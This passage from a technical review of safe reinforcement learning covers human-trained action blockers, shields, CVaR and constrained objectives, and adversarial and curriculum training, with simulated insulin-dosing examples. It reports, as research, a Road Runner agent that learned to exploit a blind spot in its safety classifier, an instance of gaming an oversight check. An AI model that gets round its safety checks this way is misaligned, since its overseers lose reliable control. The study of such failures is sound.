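| Road Runner | Agent dies on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

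Without a blocker or a penalty, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking didn't slow learning, and agents with a blocker earned more reward than those that received only the penalty. The Pong classifier also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because an agent that died at the right moment could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The first classifier worked well for 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could wait to be caught in the top right corner of the screen, a position the classifier did not classify as dangerous. Actions that the classifier missed also escaped the penalty, so training made the agent better at exploiting this error.

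Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, then retrained the classifier. Deaths fell from an average of one in every 500 frames to one in every 10,000, but did not stop. A blocker therefore needs testing against an agent that has learned to get past it, as well as on the kind of data it was trained on.

All three catastrophes were also easy to prevent at the last moment. The person only had to see that the paddle was about to enter the zone and move it up. An insulin overdose is different because no later action can remove the insulin. A blocker for the pump would have to recognise a dangerous dose hours before its full effect.

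### The cost of labelling

The blocker needs examples of catastrophes, and a person has to label many safe actions to find them. Saunders and colleagues estimated the time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to label one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours.

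The effort was that small only because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophic actions. After the agent learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000, and at that rate collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

Collecting examples of rare failures takes even more human time. The fine-tuned insulin policies failed once in 450 ten-day episodes, or about once in 1.3 million doses. If each failure provided one example, a person working at the same speed would need nearly four years without a break to collect 120. The early checkpoints failed in 17% of episodes, so collecting 120 examples from them would take about 19 days. As with the failure predictors of Uesato and colleagues, weaker agents provide examples faster, provided that they fail in the same ways as the finished agent.

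### Blocking without a human overseer

Recent methods avoid most of this labelling. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fail within a set number of steps. The labels come from the simulator, which records when the robot fails. Like Lipton and colleagues, they keep unsafe examples in a separate buffer and include a fixed share in every batch, so the predictor keeps training on failures as they become rare.

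They use the prediction to change the action instead of the reward. If the planned action would make the robot too unsafe, a shield makes the smallest correction that keeps the predicted safety high enough. When tested with pushes, noisy movements and unfamiliar terrain, the shielded robot had fewer catastrophic failures than one trained with PPO under varied conditions. Predicting further ahead caught more failures that develop slowly, but these predictions were harder to learn and could make the shield too cautious. The fear radius involves a similar compromise.

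Other shields rule out unsafe actions by calculation. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield is ready before training starts and removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices at every step. On a slippery grid with lava, agents with a shield made few mistakes and soon earned high rewards. The agent without one reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Each result is an average of five runs.

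Such a calculation requires knowing how the environment responds to each action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for environments where this is unknown. The method learns a range of possible transition probabilities from data and excludes every policy that would be unsafe under any of them. The shield becomes less restrictive as the data narrows the range. Its safety guarantee holds with high confidence during and after training, but only if the true probabilities lie within the learned range.

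## Training for the worst outcomes instead of the average

A shield must be able to recognise a dangerous action before the agent takes it. Designers can instead change the training objective to give the worst episodes more weight than an average would.

### Conditional value at risk

The most common objective of this kind is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. The fraction is called the risk level. If R is the return of an episode and q is the return that a fraction α of episodes fall to or below, then

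CVaR = E[R | R ≤ q].

At a risk level of 100%, this is the ordinary average. The policy that earns 100, or −1,000 once in 1,000 episodes, has an average of 98.9. At a risk level of 5%, only the worst 50 of 1,000 episodes count, which are one failure and 49 safe episodes:

(−1,000 + 49 × 100) / 50 = 78.

The cautious policy always earns 98.5, so its CVaR is 98.5 at every risk level. Training on the 5% CVaR therefore favours this policy, but training on the average does not.

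More generally, if the risky policy fails with probability p, and p is no larger than α, its CVaR is

100 − 1,100 × p/α.

A risk level of 5% gives a failure 20 times the weight it has in the average, which has much the same effect as a larger penalty. At a failure rate of 0.22%, the insulin study's termination penalty would lower the average by 220 and the 5% CVaR by about 4,400.

### The gradient, and how much data it needs

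The standard way to train on CVaR is a policy gradient. After each batch of N episodes, the algorithm finds the threshold q that separates the worst αN episodes from the rest, and changes the policy's weights in the direction

1/(αN) × Σ (Rᵢ − q) × Σ ∇ log π(a|s).

The first sum covers only the episodes with a return of q or less, and the second covers the steps within each of them. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would make action a more likely in state s. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, especially in episodes with returns far below q.

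The risky policy never fails in roughly 90% of 100-episode batches. In those batches, every return and the threshold equal 100, so the gradient is exactly zero. When a batch contains a failure, that one episode supplies the whole gradient.

The table shows what happens in this example as the failure becomes rarer.

| Failure rate of the risky policy | Its CVaR at the 5% level | Risk level below which the cautious policy scores higher |
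|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 78 | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.8 | 7.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8 | 0.73% |

When failures occur once in 100,000 episodes, the risky policy again scores better on 5% CVaR. Lowering the risk level corrects the ranking but doesn't add any failures to the batch.

The example is also optimistic, because every safe episode earns the same return. In the insulin study, returns vary with the patient's meals. At a failure rate of 0.22%, failures would make up only 4.4% of the worst twentieth of episodes. The rest would be difficult but survivable, and training would mostly improve those.

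A risk level below the failure rate can also hide improvements. If a policy fails in 10% of episodes and every failure earns −1,000, its 5% CVaR is −1,000. Reducing the failure rate to 6% leaves the CVaR unchanged, so the training objective doesn't reward the improvement. CVaR also doesn't help if the return only records failure, with −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For failure rate p and risk level α, CVaR is then −p/α until p reaches α and −1 after that, so it never reverses the average's ranking of two policies.

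The risk level should therefore be somewhat above the failure rate, p, and the batch needs at least 3/p episodes for a 95% chance of including a failure. For the fine-tuned insulin policies, 3/p is about 1,360 ten-day episodes, or 37 simulated years, for each update. That is more than twice the data used in an entire training run from scratch. As training lowers the failure rate, the risk level has to fall and the batch has to grow.

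### Blindness to success

Training with gradients from only the worst episodes can also fail to find the solution to the task. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this blindness to success and demonstrates it in a small maze. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a zone where, in one episode out of five, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose by taking the detour, so the short path has the better average return, although the long path has the better 5% CVaR.

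The standard CVaR gradient never learned the long path. Early in training, the agent either met the guard or never reached the target in the worst 5% of episodes. It learned to avoid the guard, and at one point it took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch. None of those successes was among the worst 5%, so none affected the policy. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches all earned exactly −32, because the agent reached neither the guard nor the target. Because Rᵢ equaled q throughout the tail, the gradient vanished. Like the insulin policies that never gave their patient any insulin, the final policy was perfectly predictable but useless, earning −32 in every episode.

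Greenberg and colleagues prove that escape from such a flat tail is very unlikely. Suppose that a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, and β is larger than the risk level α. The gradient stays at zero unless a batch happens to contain fewer than αN of these episodes, although it should contain βN on average. The probability that this happens at least once in n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

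With 400 episodes per batch, a risk level of 5% and a quarter of the episodes in the flat tail, this probability is less than one in ten million, even over a million updates. In the maze, the flat tail covered 90% of the episodes.

Larger batches make the problem worse because the batch size N appears in the exponent. Starting from a policy trained on the average didn't help, because that policy already preferred the short path. The problem isn't limited to policy gradients. An agent that learned the whole distribution of returns and trained on the lower part of it also ended at −32.

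This is more permanent than the zero gradients in the earlier example, where the next failure restores the gradient. A flat tail is a risk early in training, when many episodes fail and a fixed score for failure gives them all the same return. In the insulin task, failed episodes have different returns because each patient's glucose takes a different course before the failure, so the gradient would not vanish completely.

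### A tightening risk level and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The risk level starts at 100%, so that the agent first learns from all its episodes, and falls in a straight line to its final value over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, a sampler makes difficult conditions more common. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw the conditions for most of the batch, such as the chance of a guard and the size of the payment, from the sampler. Draw the rest, usually 20%, from the ordinary distribution.
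2. Run the episodes, and use the ones with ordinary conditions to estimate the return threshold for the current risk level.
3. Move the sampler towards the conditions that led to the lowest returns.
4. Update the policy on the episodes below the threshold. Weight each one by how likely its conditions are in ordinary use compared with the sampler, as in importance sampling.

The sampler separates the difficulty of an episode's conditions from the quality of the agent's decisions. For example, if the agent takes the long path while a guard is on duty, the conditions are hard but the return is good, and the policy can learn from that episode early in training. The episodes with ordinary conditions keep other situations in the sample in case the agent develops a new weakness.

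Both parts were necessary in the maze. With the sampler alone, the agent never learned the long path. When training used only the tightening risk level, the agent learned the short path while the level was still high and had stopped trying the long one by the time the level fell.

| Training method in the maze | Average return | CVaR at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the average | 4 | −63 |
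| Standard CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

In a driving game, the agent followed an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. CeSoR lowered the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% and eliminated the rare collisions that occurred when the agent was trained on the average. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR. In the third task, the agent rented servers to handle web requests, which surged suddenly about once every 72 episodes. CeSoR's cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 44% below that of ordinary training, and its average cost was only 7% higher. The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient kept eight servers running at all times, while the one trained with CeSoR usually kept five and added more during a surge.

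These hazards were not very rare. The car ahead braked hard in about 4% of full-length episodes and the surges occurred in about 1.4%, both above the risk level of 1%. Even without the sampler, a batch of 400 driving episodes would contain about 16 with hard braking. The sampler would matter much more for a failure that occurs once in thousands of episodes, but it can only help if the designer controls the condition that causes the failure. The results show the spread between test episodes but not between training runs.

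### Learning from quantiles

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, address the wasted data without requiring control of the environment. They use the fact that CVaR is an average of quantiles. The quantile at level β is the return that the policy falls short of in a fraction β of episodes, and averaging the quantiles for all levels between 0 and α gives the CVaR. Their objective is

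(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × (average quantile between 0 and α),

where ω is between 0 and 1. Both terms have the same value, so the objective is still CVaR, but the second term gives a gradient that uses every episode.

To calculate that gradient, a network learns the quantiles of the future return from each state. Each episode starts with a random level between 0 and α, and the quantile at that level is the target. After every step, the algorithm subtracts the reward received from the target and finds the remaining target's quantile level in the new state. In the simplest version, an action that falls short of the target becomes much less likely, with a weight of 1 − β. An action that meets the target becomes slightly more likely, with a weight of β, so good episodes also contribute to the gradient.

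Luo and Delage tested the method on three tasks with ten training seeds and only 20 episodes per update. They gave each task a random reward that a cautious agent should avoid and used risk levels of 10% or 20%.

- In a maze, the standard CVaR gradient failed because of a flat tail. The new method quickly settled on the long, safe path. A rival method that caps high returns also earned well but did not find the safe path in every run.
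- In a task of landing a spacecraft, a landing on the right side brought the random reward. Only the new method learned to land on the left nearly every time.
- In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the standard gradient avoided the random reward but learned slowly, and two rivals learned quickly but did not avoid it consistently. The new method did both.

The experiments show that CVaR training can work with much smaller batches when bad outcomes are common. But with a failure rate of one in 1,000, 98% of batches of 20 episodes would contain no failure. The network also stores a limited number of quantiles. If it stored 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest would be at the 0.5% level, so a failure with a probability of 0.1% would not affect any of the values for the starting state. It is unknown whether the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary start. Luo and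 Delage suggest reducing ω to zero during training, so that the final stage uses the standard CVaR gradient.

### Limiting the expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the average return as the goal but adds a limit. The environment gives a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those with

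expected cost ≤ d.

Many algorithms turn this into a penalty that adjusts itself. They maximise

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of a unit of cost. After each batch, the algorithm raises λ if the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below, but never to less than zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)).

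The step size η determines how fast λ changes. The designer chooses an acceptable cost instead of a penalty, and that choice is usually easier to justify.

Because the limit d applies to the average cost, it permits rare disasters, such as a cost of 25,000 once in 1,000 episodes when the limit is 25. Scoring each failure as 1 avoids this and makes d the failure rate the designer accepts. Limiting the CVaR of the cost instead makes a difference only if costs can take values other than 0 and 1. Otherwise, a limit of d < 1 on the CVaR at level α is the same as a limit of αd on the average.

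Even with the right limit, each batch provides very little information about rare failures for updating λ. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 episodes and the policy fails twice as often. λ should rise, but about 82% of batches of 100 episodes contain no failure, and each of those lowers it. Batches with a failure raise λ by much more, so it rises on average, but the random variation from batch to batch is about 4.5 times as large as the average change. It would take about 20 batches for the accumulated average change to equal the accumulated random variation, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

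A limit of zero prevents λ from falling, but λ may still rise too slowly. Suppose the risky policy earns 100 per episode before any penalty and fails once in 1,000 episodes, while the cautious policy earns 98.5. The cautious policy scores higher only if λ exceeds 1,500. With a step size of 0.1, λ rises by an average of 0.0001 per batch, so it would take 15 million batches to reach 1,500 from zero. In practice, most of the increase would come early in training, when failures are common, so the final penalty for a failure would depend mainly on how often the agent failed early on.

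Even a correct cost weight λ has no effect in a batch without a failure, because the cost gradient it multiplies is zero. Algorithms that learn to predict cost from older data can retain some information from earlier batches, as long as later training doesn't erase it.

### Constrained methods against a built-in guarantee

Constrained methods can also fail when violations are common, as they did in the tests of the Minmax penalty. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports a larger comparison. The first task was to steer a simulated vehicle along a winding path that repeatedly left its lane, and the second was to fly a drone around a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling. Following either path exactly would have broken the safety rule in every episode, so a policy had to give up some accuracy to stay safe.

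Their method, PS2-RL, is a shield with a mathematical guarantee. It relies on a small region that is known to be safe, such as the states close to a steady hover, where a simple controller can keep the drone indefinitely. The method has two phases:

1. Train a backup policy to return to that region as quickly as possible without breaking the safety rule.
2. Train the task policy. At every step, the shield simulates the backup policy for the next one or two seconds and replaces the planned action with the nearest one that keeps a safe return possible.

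The learned backup policy needs no separate proof, because the shield treats any state from which the policy cannot recover as off limits.

The researchers compared PS2-RL with seven other methods, including a version of PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy. Two used soft actor-critic, one with a penalty of 1 for each unsafe step and the other with a penalty of 1,000. Two were constrained methods with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a limit of zero. One of these used a Lagrange multiplier and the other used constrained policy optimisation. The last two were shields. One used a barrier function to restrict actions near the boundary, and the other was a predictive shield that switched to a recovery policy when necessary. The researchers trained each method with ten seeds, selected one checkpoint per run using ten episodes, and then tested it on 1,000. An episode counted as safe only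 if no step broke the rule.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: worst run | Lane: position error | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: worst run | Loop: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 0% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 99.8% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 0% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 0% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 0% | 10.62 m |
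| Barrier function | 100% | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Predictive shield | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 100% | 0.59 m |

Both constrained methods had at least one run in each task that was unsafe in every test episode, even though the limit was zero. Rare costs cannot explain this, because the task gave the policy an incentive to break the rule in every episode. The runs also differed widely, so the overall percentages are a poor guide to how any single policy behaves.

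The large penalty was almost as safe as the guaranteed method, but its position error was about twice as large. In the loop task, its worst run had two unsafe episodes in 1,000, and no violation in any run exceeded 4 mm. Of all the results, this one most resembles a policy that fails rarely. Ten thousand safe episodes in one task would by themselves bound PS2-RL's average failure rate at 0.03%, if the episodes were independent, and 1,000 episodes bound the rate for any single run at 0.3%, so any stronger claim has to rely on the proof.

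The task policy had not learned to be safe by itself. When Yun and colleagues removed the shield from the best drone policy after training, it hit the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes. When they added the same shield to a drone policy trained without one, every episode was safe, but training with the shield reduced errors in position, speed and orientation by 41% to 45%.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

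- The designer knows the exact equations of motion, which contain no randomness, and the controls enter them linearly.
- The shield knows the current state exactly. Yun and colleagues leave safety rules based on camera images or other perception to future work.
- There is a steady state, such as a hover, that a simple controller can maintain, with a surrounding region that is provably safe.
- Every episode starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover. In the experiments, the researchers rejected starting states that failed this check.
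- The equations are smooth enough, and the shield acts often enough, that checking the rule at separate moments also covers the time between them.

The tests used the same equations as the shield, so the perfect record does not show what would happen if the equations were slightly wrong. The researchers have not yet tried the method on hardware.

The insulin task violates the first two assumptions because its meals are random and its sensor is noisy, but part of the idea may still apply. The natural backup policy is to stop the pump, and the worst case for low glucose is that the patient eats nothing. A shield could therefore check before each dose whether glucose would stay above a safe level afterward with no more insulin and no food. This check would rely on estimates of how much insulin is still active and how strongly the patient responds to it, and an error in either could let a fatal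 dose through.

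## Changing what the agent trains on and what it is able to do

A policy learns only from the situations that occur in training and can take only the actions its designer makes available. In the insulin study, changing either the training situations or the available actions had a large effect on the failure rate.

### New meals in every training episode

A virtual patient in the insulin study has a 95% chance of eating each of three main meals and a 30% chance of eating each of three snacks, with varying times and sizes. Fox and colleagues changed the environment seed at every reset during training, so the meals and sensor noise were new each time. On seven patients who were hard to control, the failure rate was 0.15% with new seeds and 2.05% with a fixed seed.

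A fixed seed can leave out rare combinations of events. If it repeats the same 20 days throughout training, the chance that those days include two skipped main meals in a row is only about 14%, so most policies would never train on that situation. With new seeds in each of 300 rounds, it would occur about 45 times.

A policy can also learn to rely on patterns that will not recur. When Fox and colleagues made meal times more predictable in a separate experiment on one adult, the median risk score fell by 24% for the learned policies and by 12% for the PID controller. This suggests that the learned policies make more use of regular meals.

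Most of the difference in failure rates between new and fixed seeds came from one patient, the adult whose policies also failed most often in other experiments. If the test had the same design as the main one, with 2,100 episodes for seven patients, the rates correspond to about 3 failures with new seeds and 43 with a fixed seed. If 40 of those 43 were that adult's, the other six patients had only three failures in 1,800 episodes with the fixed seed, too few to show any benefit from changing it. Even for that adult, one bad training run could explain much of the difference.

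Fox and colleagues also found that training rounds that were too short could lead to dangerous policies, though they give no figures for this.

### A safer range of actions

The policy network outputs a number between −1 and 1. Fox and colleagues treated every negative number as no insulin and scaled the positive ones so that the largest dose was 43.2 times the patient's background dose, roughly enough for a normal meal. An untrained network whose outputs scatter around zero therefore gives no insulin about half the time.

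When the researchers removed the negative half of the network's output range for one child, the failure rate rose from 0 to 6.6%, or about 20 failures if they ran 300 episodes. If the new range ran evenly from no insulin to the maximum, an output in the middle would give half a meal's dose every five minutes. To give only the background dose, the network would have to keep its output in the lowest 2.3% of the range, where a small upward error could double the dose.

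This effect is large, but it comes from a single patient. Fox and colleagues had also tuned their other settings on this child and two other patients, so those settings suited the original range.

Fox and colleagues also tested the scaling. The virtual patients need between 16 and 68 units of insulin a day, so a maximum that suits a large adult would be dangerous for a small child. Without scaling for each patient, the median risk score of the four most failure-prone patients rose from 9.92 to 11.23. They do not report how the failure rate changed.

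Such a range limits each dose but not the total. A policy could still give a meal-sized dose every five minutes, so it has to learn when to stop.

### Environments the agent has not seen

With new seeds, the insulin policies faced new days with the same patient. In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied how well agents avoid a known danger when its location changes. Their environments were five-by-five grids with one goal cell and one lava cell, and entering the lava counted as a catastrophe. They trained DQN agents on 1 to 1,000 layouts and tested them on new layouts from the same distribution.

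The agents performed almost perfectly on 1,000 training layouts but still entered the lava on some new ones. In the harder version of the task, where the agent saw only the cells around it and had to explore, catastrophe rates were as high as about 9%. The researchers considered it acceptable for an agent that could not find the goal to wander until time ran out, but it often entered the lava instead.

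Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was to average the value estimates of an ensemble of nine networks, each trained separately from different initial weights. The other was to add a blocker, a classifier that learned from the agent's own training which moves lead into lava. If the blocker rated the agent's preferred move as more than 50% likely to be catastrophic, the agent tried its next choice. If no move was acceptable, the episode ended.

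Both remedies reduced catastrophes substantially but did not eliminate them. The ensemble takes nine times as much training. With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the ordinary agent, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves. The blocker acts only at the last moment, like the one Saunders and colleagues trained on human decisions.

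An ensemble can correct a mistake made by a few of its networks, but not one that most of them share. If each of nine networks independently chose a fatal move in 5% of layouts, a majority would do so in only about 1 in 30,000 layouts. Since the ensembles still had catastrophes, the networks probably shared many of their mistakes, as you would expect from networks trained on the same layouts.

Kenton and colleagues added CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, in the July 2019 version of their paper. Similar remedies worked less well there and did not significantly reduce catastrophes. Disagreement among the networks still helped predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, so an agent could use that disagreement as a signal to ask a person for help.

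### Practising on harder situations

Designers can add harder training situations rather than more of the same kind. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks had, which reduced its failure rate about 20-fold. Fewer than 20 of the training tracks could have come from the ordinary distribution, so the agent learned to drive ordinary tracks almost entirely by practising on harder ones.

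For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 recorded episodes from another trained agent as demonstrations. These demonstrations made up half of every training batch and reduced the failure rate about fourfold. The reduction is a rough estimate reported without counts, because they made this change only to obtain agents that failed rarely enough for their search experiments.

Sharper turns were a good choice because a car that can take a sharp bend can usually take a gentle one. But for many tasks, designers do not know in advance which situations are hard, or training on hard cases teaches habits that are wrong in ordinary ones. One alternative is to use the policy's own results to decide what it should practice.

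### Restarting where the policy does badly

A simulator can start an episode from any saved state, so the agent can practise a dangerous moment without first having to reach it. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, use this in a method called RARE:

1. During training, save states that are unfamiliar or for which the network's value estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next.
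2. Every 10,000 episodes, run the policy repeatedly from each saved state and each ordinary starting state to estimate its success rate.
3. Calculate the regret of each state, which is the best success rate seen so far from similar states minus the current one.
4. Start more episodes from states with high regret, but keep using the ordinary starting states so that the policy does not forget them.

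Choosing training states by regret, the gap between the best achievable success rate and the agent's own, keeps the agent from practicing where it can't improve. Suppose a car succeeds 60% of the time from one state, where nothing better is possible, and 80% of the time from another, where 99% is possible. The car fails more often from the first state, but its regret there is zero, compared with 19 percentage points in the second.

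On one racetrack map, where crashing into a wall ended the episode, the policy trained with RARE reached the goal with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for DQN and 0.65 for Go-Explore, a method that restarts from rarely visited states. On another map the methods performed about equally. Gros and colleagues averaged only over training runs that reached the goal at all. On a map with an unavoidably risky section, replacing regret with the plain failure rate made the agent train too much in that section and produced a worse final policy.

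A policy that misses its goal a quarter of the time fails too often for its failures to count as rare. During training, the estimated success rates were accurate only to within five percentage points, so the method would not detect an ordinary starting state from which the policy fails once in 500 episodes. It could detect a state saved shortly before the failure, from which the policy fails often, but only if the agent had already reached that state.

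Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, start up to half of the training episodes from what they call bug states, where the policy does worse than it could. Finding the best possible result for a state usually takes too much computation, so they compare pairs of states in which one is strictly easier than the other, for example because it has one obstacle fewer. They run the policy several times from both states and count the easier one as a bug if the policy gets less reward from it every time.

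They compared this with ordinary training in six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The number of bugs fell clearly in two tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway, and slightly in two others. The results for crossing an intersection and for a walking robot were mixed. High-reward policies also became slightly less common.

Eniser and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. In hard tasks, training on bugs made the policy forget how to solve the task from ordinary starting states. In tasks with few bugs, the policy could overfit, learning those particular states instead of a general skill. They also counted bugs in the same set of states they drew training starts from, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new states.

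### Training against an adversary

The methods for finding failures with fewer tests can also become part of training. In one proposed scheme, a second agent, the adversary, controls the environment and tries to cause a catastrophe:

1. The agent and the adversary play out an episode.
2. If it ends in catastrophe, it joins the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the count of safe games returns to zero.
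3. If it does not, the adversary receives −1 and they play again.
4. After N safe games in a row, the agent may act in the real environment.

If the agent and the adversary stayed fixed, N safe games would put an upper bound of about 3/N on how often this adversary succeeds. Even that bound is too optimistic, because the scheme keeps playing until a series of safe games occurs. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of catastrophe that the adversary hasn't learned to cause. Searching all possible environments would cover those too, but the number of environments grows exponentially with episode length.

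The scheme also needs a judge to decide which episodes are catastrophic and whether the adversary's situations are plausible. Otherwise, the adversary could win by creating situations that no policy could survive, such as the truck collisions that braking could not have prevented.

### When extra danger changes the best policy

All these methods make dangerous situations more common in training than in deployment. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains when this is harmful. As long as training still includes every situation that can occur in deployment, changing how often each one occurs alters the optimal policy only if it affects something the agent cannot work out from its observations.

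For example, adding sharp bends to training is harmless if the driver can see the road, because the best way to take a gentle bend stays the same however many sharp bends there are.

Unannounced meals are different. Suppose an insulin policy considers giving a dose shortly before lunch. If the patient eats, the dose gains 10 points, and if the patient skips lunch, it loses 100. With lunch skipped 5% of the time, the average result is

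0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5,

so the policy should give the dose. If half of all lunches are skipped in training, the average is −45, and the policy learns to withhold a dose that would usually help. If the patient announced meals, the policy could wait for the announcement, and the share of skipped lunches would not matter.

The condition describes the optimal policy, which a real network may not reach. Extra practice on visible dangers can still make a network worse at ordinary situations, as it did in some of Eniser and colleagues' tasks. The condition also does not cover Uesato and colleagues' training on sharper tracks, which included hardly any ordinary tracks. The success of that training relied on the agent's ability to generalise.

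One way to correct the distortion is to change only what the agent can observe. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) presents SAMPLR, a method that makes the hidden conditions follow their true probabilities, given everything the agent has observed so far. In the lunch example, training could include more days with difficult glucose levels than usual, but the patient would still skip lunch after any given morning as often as in ordinary use.

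Another way is to give the extra dangerous episodes less weight. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) consider rare events that occur regardless of what the agent does. Learning is slow and noisy when these events occur at their natural rate, so Frank and colleagues make them more common in a simulator and use importance sampling to correct the estimates.

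Suppose that the risky policy from earlier earns −1,000 whenever an outside event occurs, which happens in one episode in 1,000, and 100 otherwise. If the simulator raises the probability of the event to one in ten, the policy's raw average falls from 98.9 to −10. The correct weights are 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 for episodes with the event and 0.999/0.9 = 1.11 for the others. The average is then

0.1 × 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 1.11 × 100 = 98.9.

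In this example, weighting the returns directly does not make the estimate more precise, because ordinary episodes count as either 111 or nothing. The tester should instead measure each return relative to the usual 100. Only episodes with the event then contribute, and the standard deviation per episode falls from 35 to 3.3, so the estimate needs about a hundredth as many episodes.

With the correction, the risky policy again has the higher average score (98.9 versus 98.5 for the cautious policy), so an agent trained on the weighted episodes would learn to take the risk. Without the weights, the cautious policy would score higher if the event occurred in more than 0.14% of training episodes, so leaving them out has much the same effect as a larger penalty. If the penalty already reflects the true harm, designers should use the weights. If it is too small, leaving out the weights may help,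 but doing so could make the policy too cautious in other situations.

### New patients

Changing how often situations occur in training does not prepare a policy for a patient whose body responds differently. Insulin policies trained on one patient and transferred to another had no catastrophic failures before fine-tuning, but their median risk score was 10.31, worse than the PID controller's 8.86.

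Kwon, Lamp and Feng tested constrained methods under a similar shift in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight algorithms on one virtual patient per age group and type of diabetes, then tested each policy on nine others. Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes lasted seven. Their main measure was time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

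Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time for the training patients, but only 74% to 78% for the new patients. A risk index that penalises both high and low glucose rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range only 37% of the time even for the training patients, so its score had little room to fall.

A constraint on expected cost applies only to the conditions in which the algorithm measured the cost. If a new patient is twice as sensitive to insulin as the patients in training, a policy that satisfied the constraint may still give doses that are far too large.

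### A shield that predicts glucose

Kwon and colleagues added a shield that checks actions while the policy runs, using a learned model that predicts glucose up to two hours ahead. The model combines several typical patterns of glucose change, with weights fitted to the current patient's recent data, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining. Its predictions were off by 2.8 mg/dL on average.

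What the shield does depends on the patient's current glucose level:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks all insulin and recommends fast-acting carbohydrate. This rule does not depend on the predictions.
- Between 60 and 80, it leaves the decision to the policy, because small prediction errors in this range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.
- At 80 or above, it takes the doses that the policy considers most likely, combines each with every possible meal recommendation, and predicts the result. It makes an action less likely if predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.

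The lower threshold leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the model overestimates glucose by more than this margin with probability at most α, an action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 for the prediction period with probability at least 1 − α.

This guarantee holds only if the value of α is valid for the new patient, and it covers only one prediction period at a time. If α were 1% for each two-hour period and the errors were independent, glucose could fall below 70 at least once in 57% of weeks. The policy can also still choose an action that fails the check, because the shield only lowers the probability of such actions.

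The table shows changes in time in range, in percentage points. The second column compares new patients with training patients, and the remaining columns show the shield's effect on new patients. The first algorithm is constrained policy optimisation, the next two adjust a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, and the rest are other constrained methods, listed by abbreviation.

| Algorithm | New patients, no shield | Shield: type 1 | Shield: type 2 with pump | Shield: type 2 without pump |
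|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −10.6 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | −10.1 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| TRPO-Lag | −8.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| RCPO | −8.9 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
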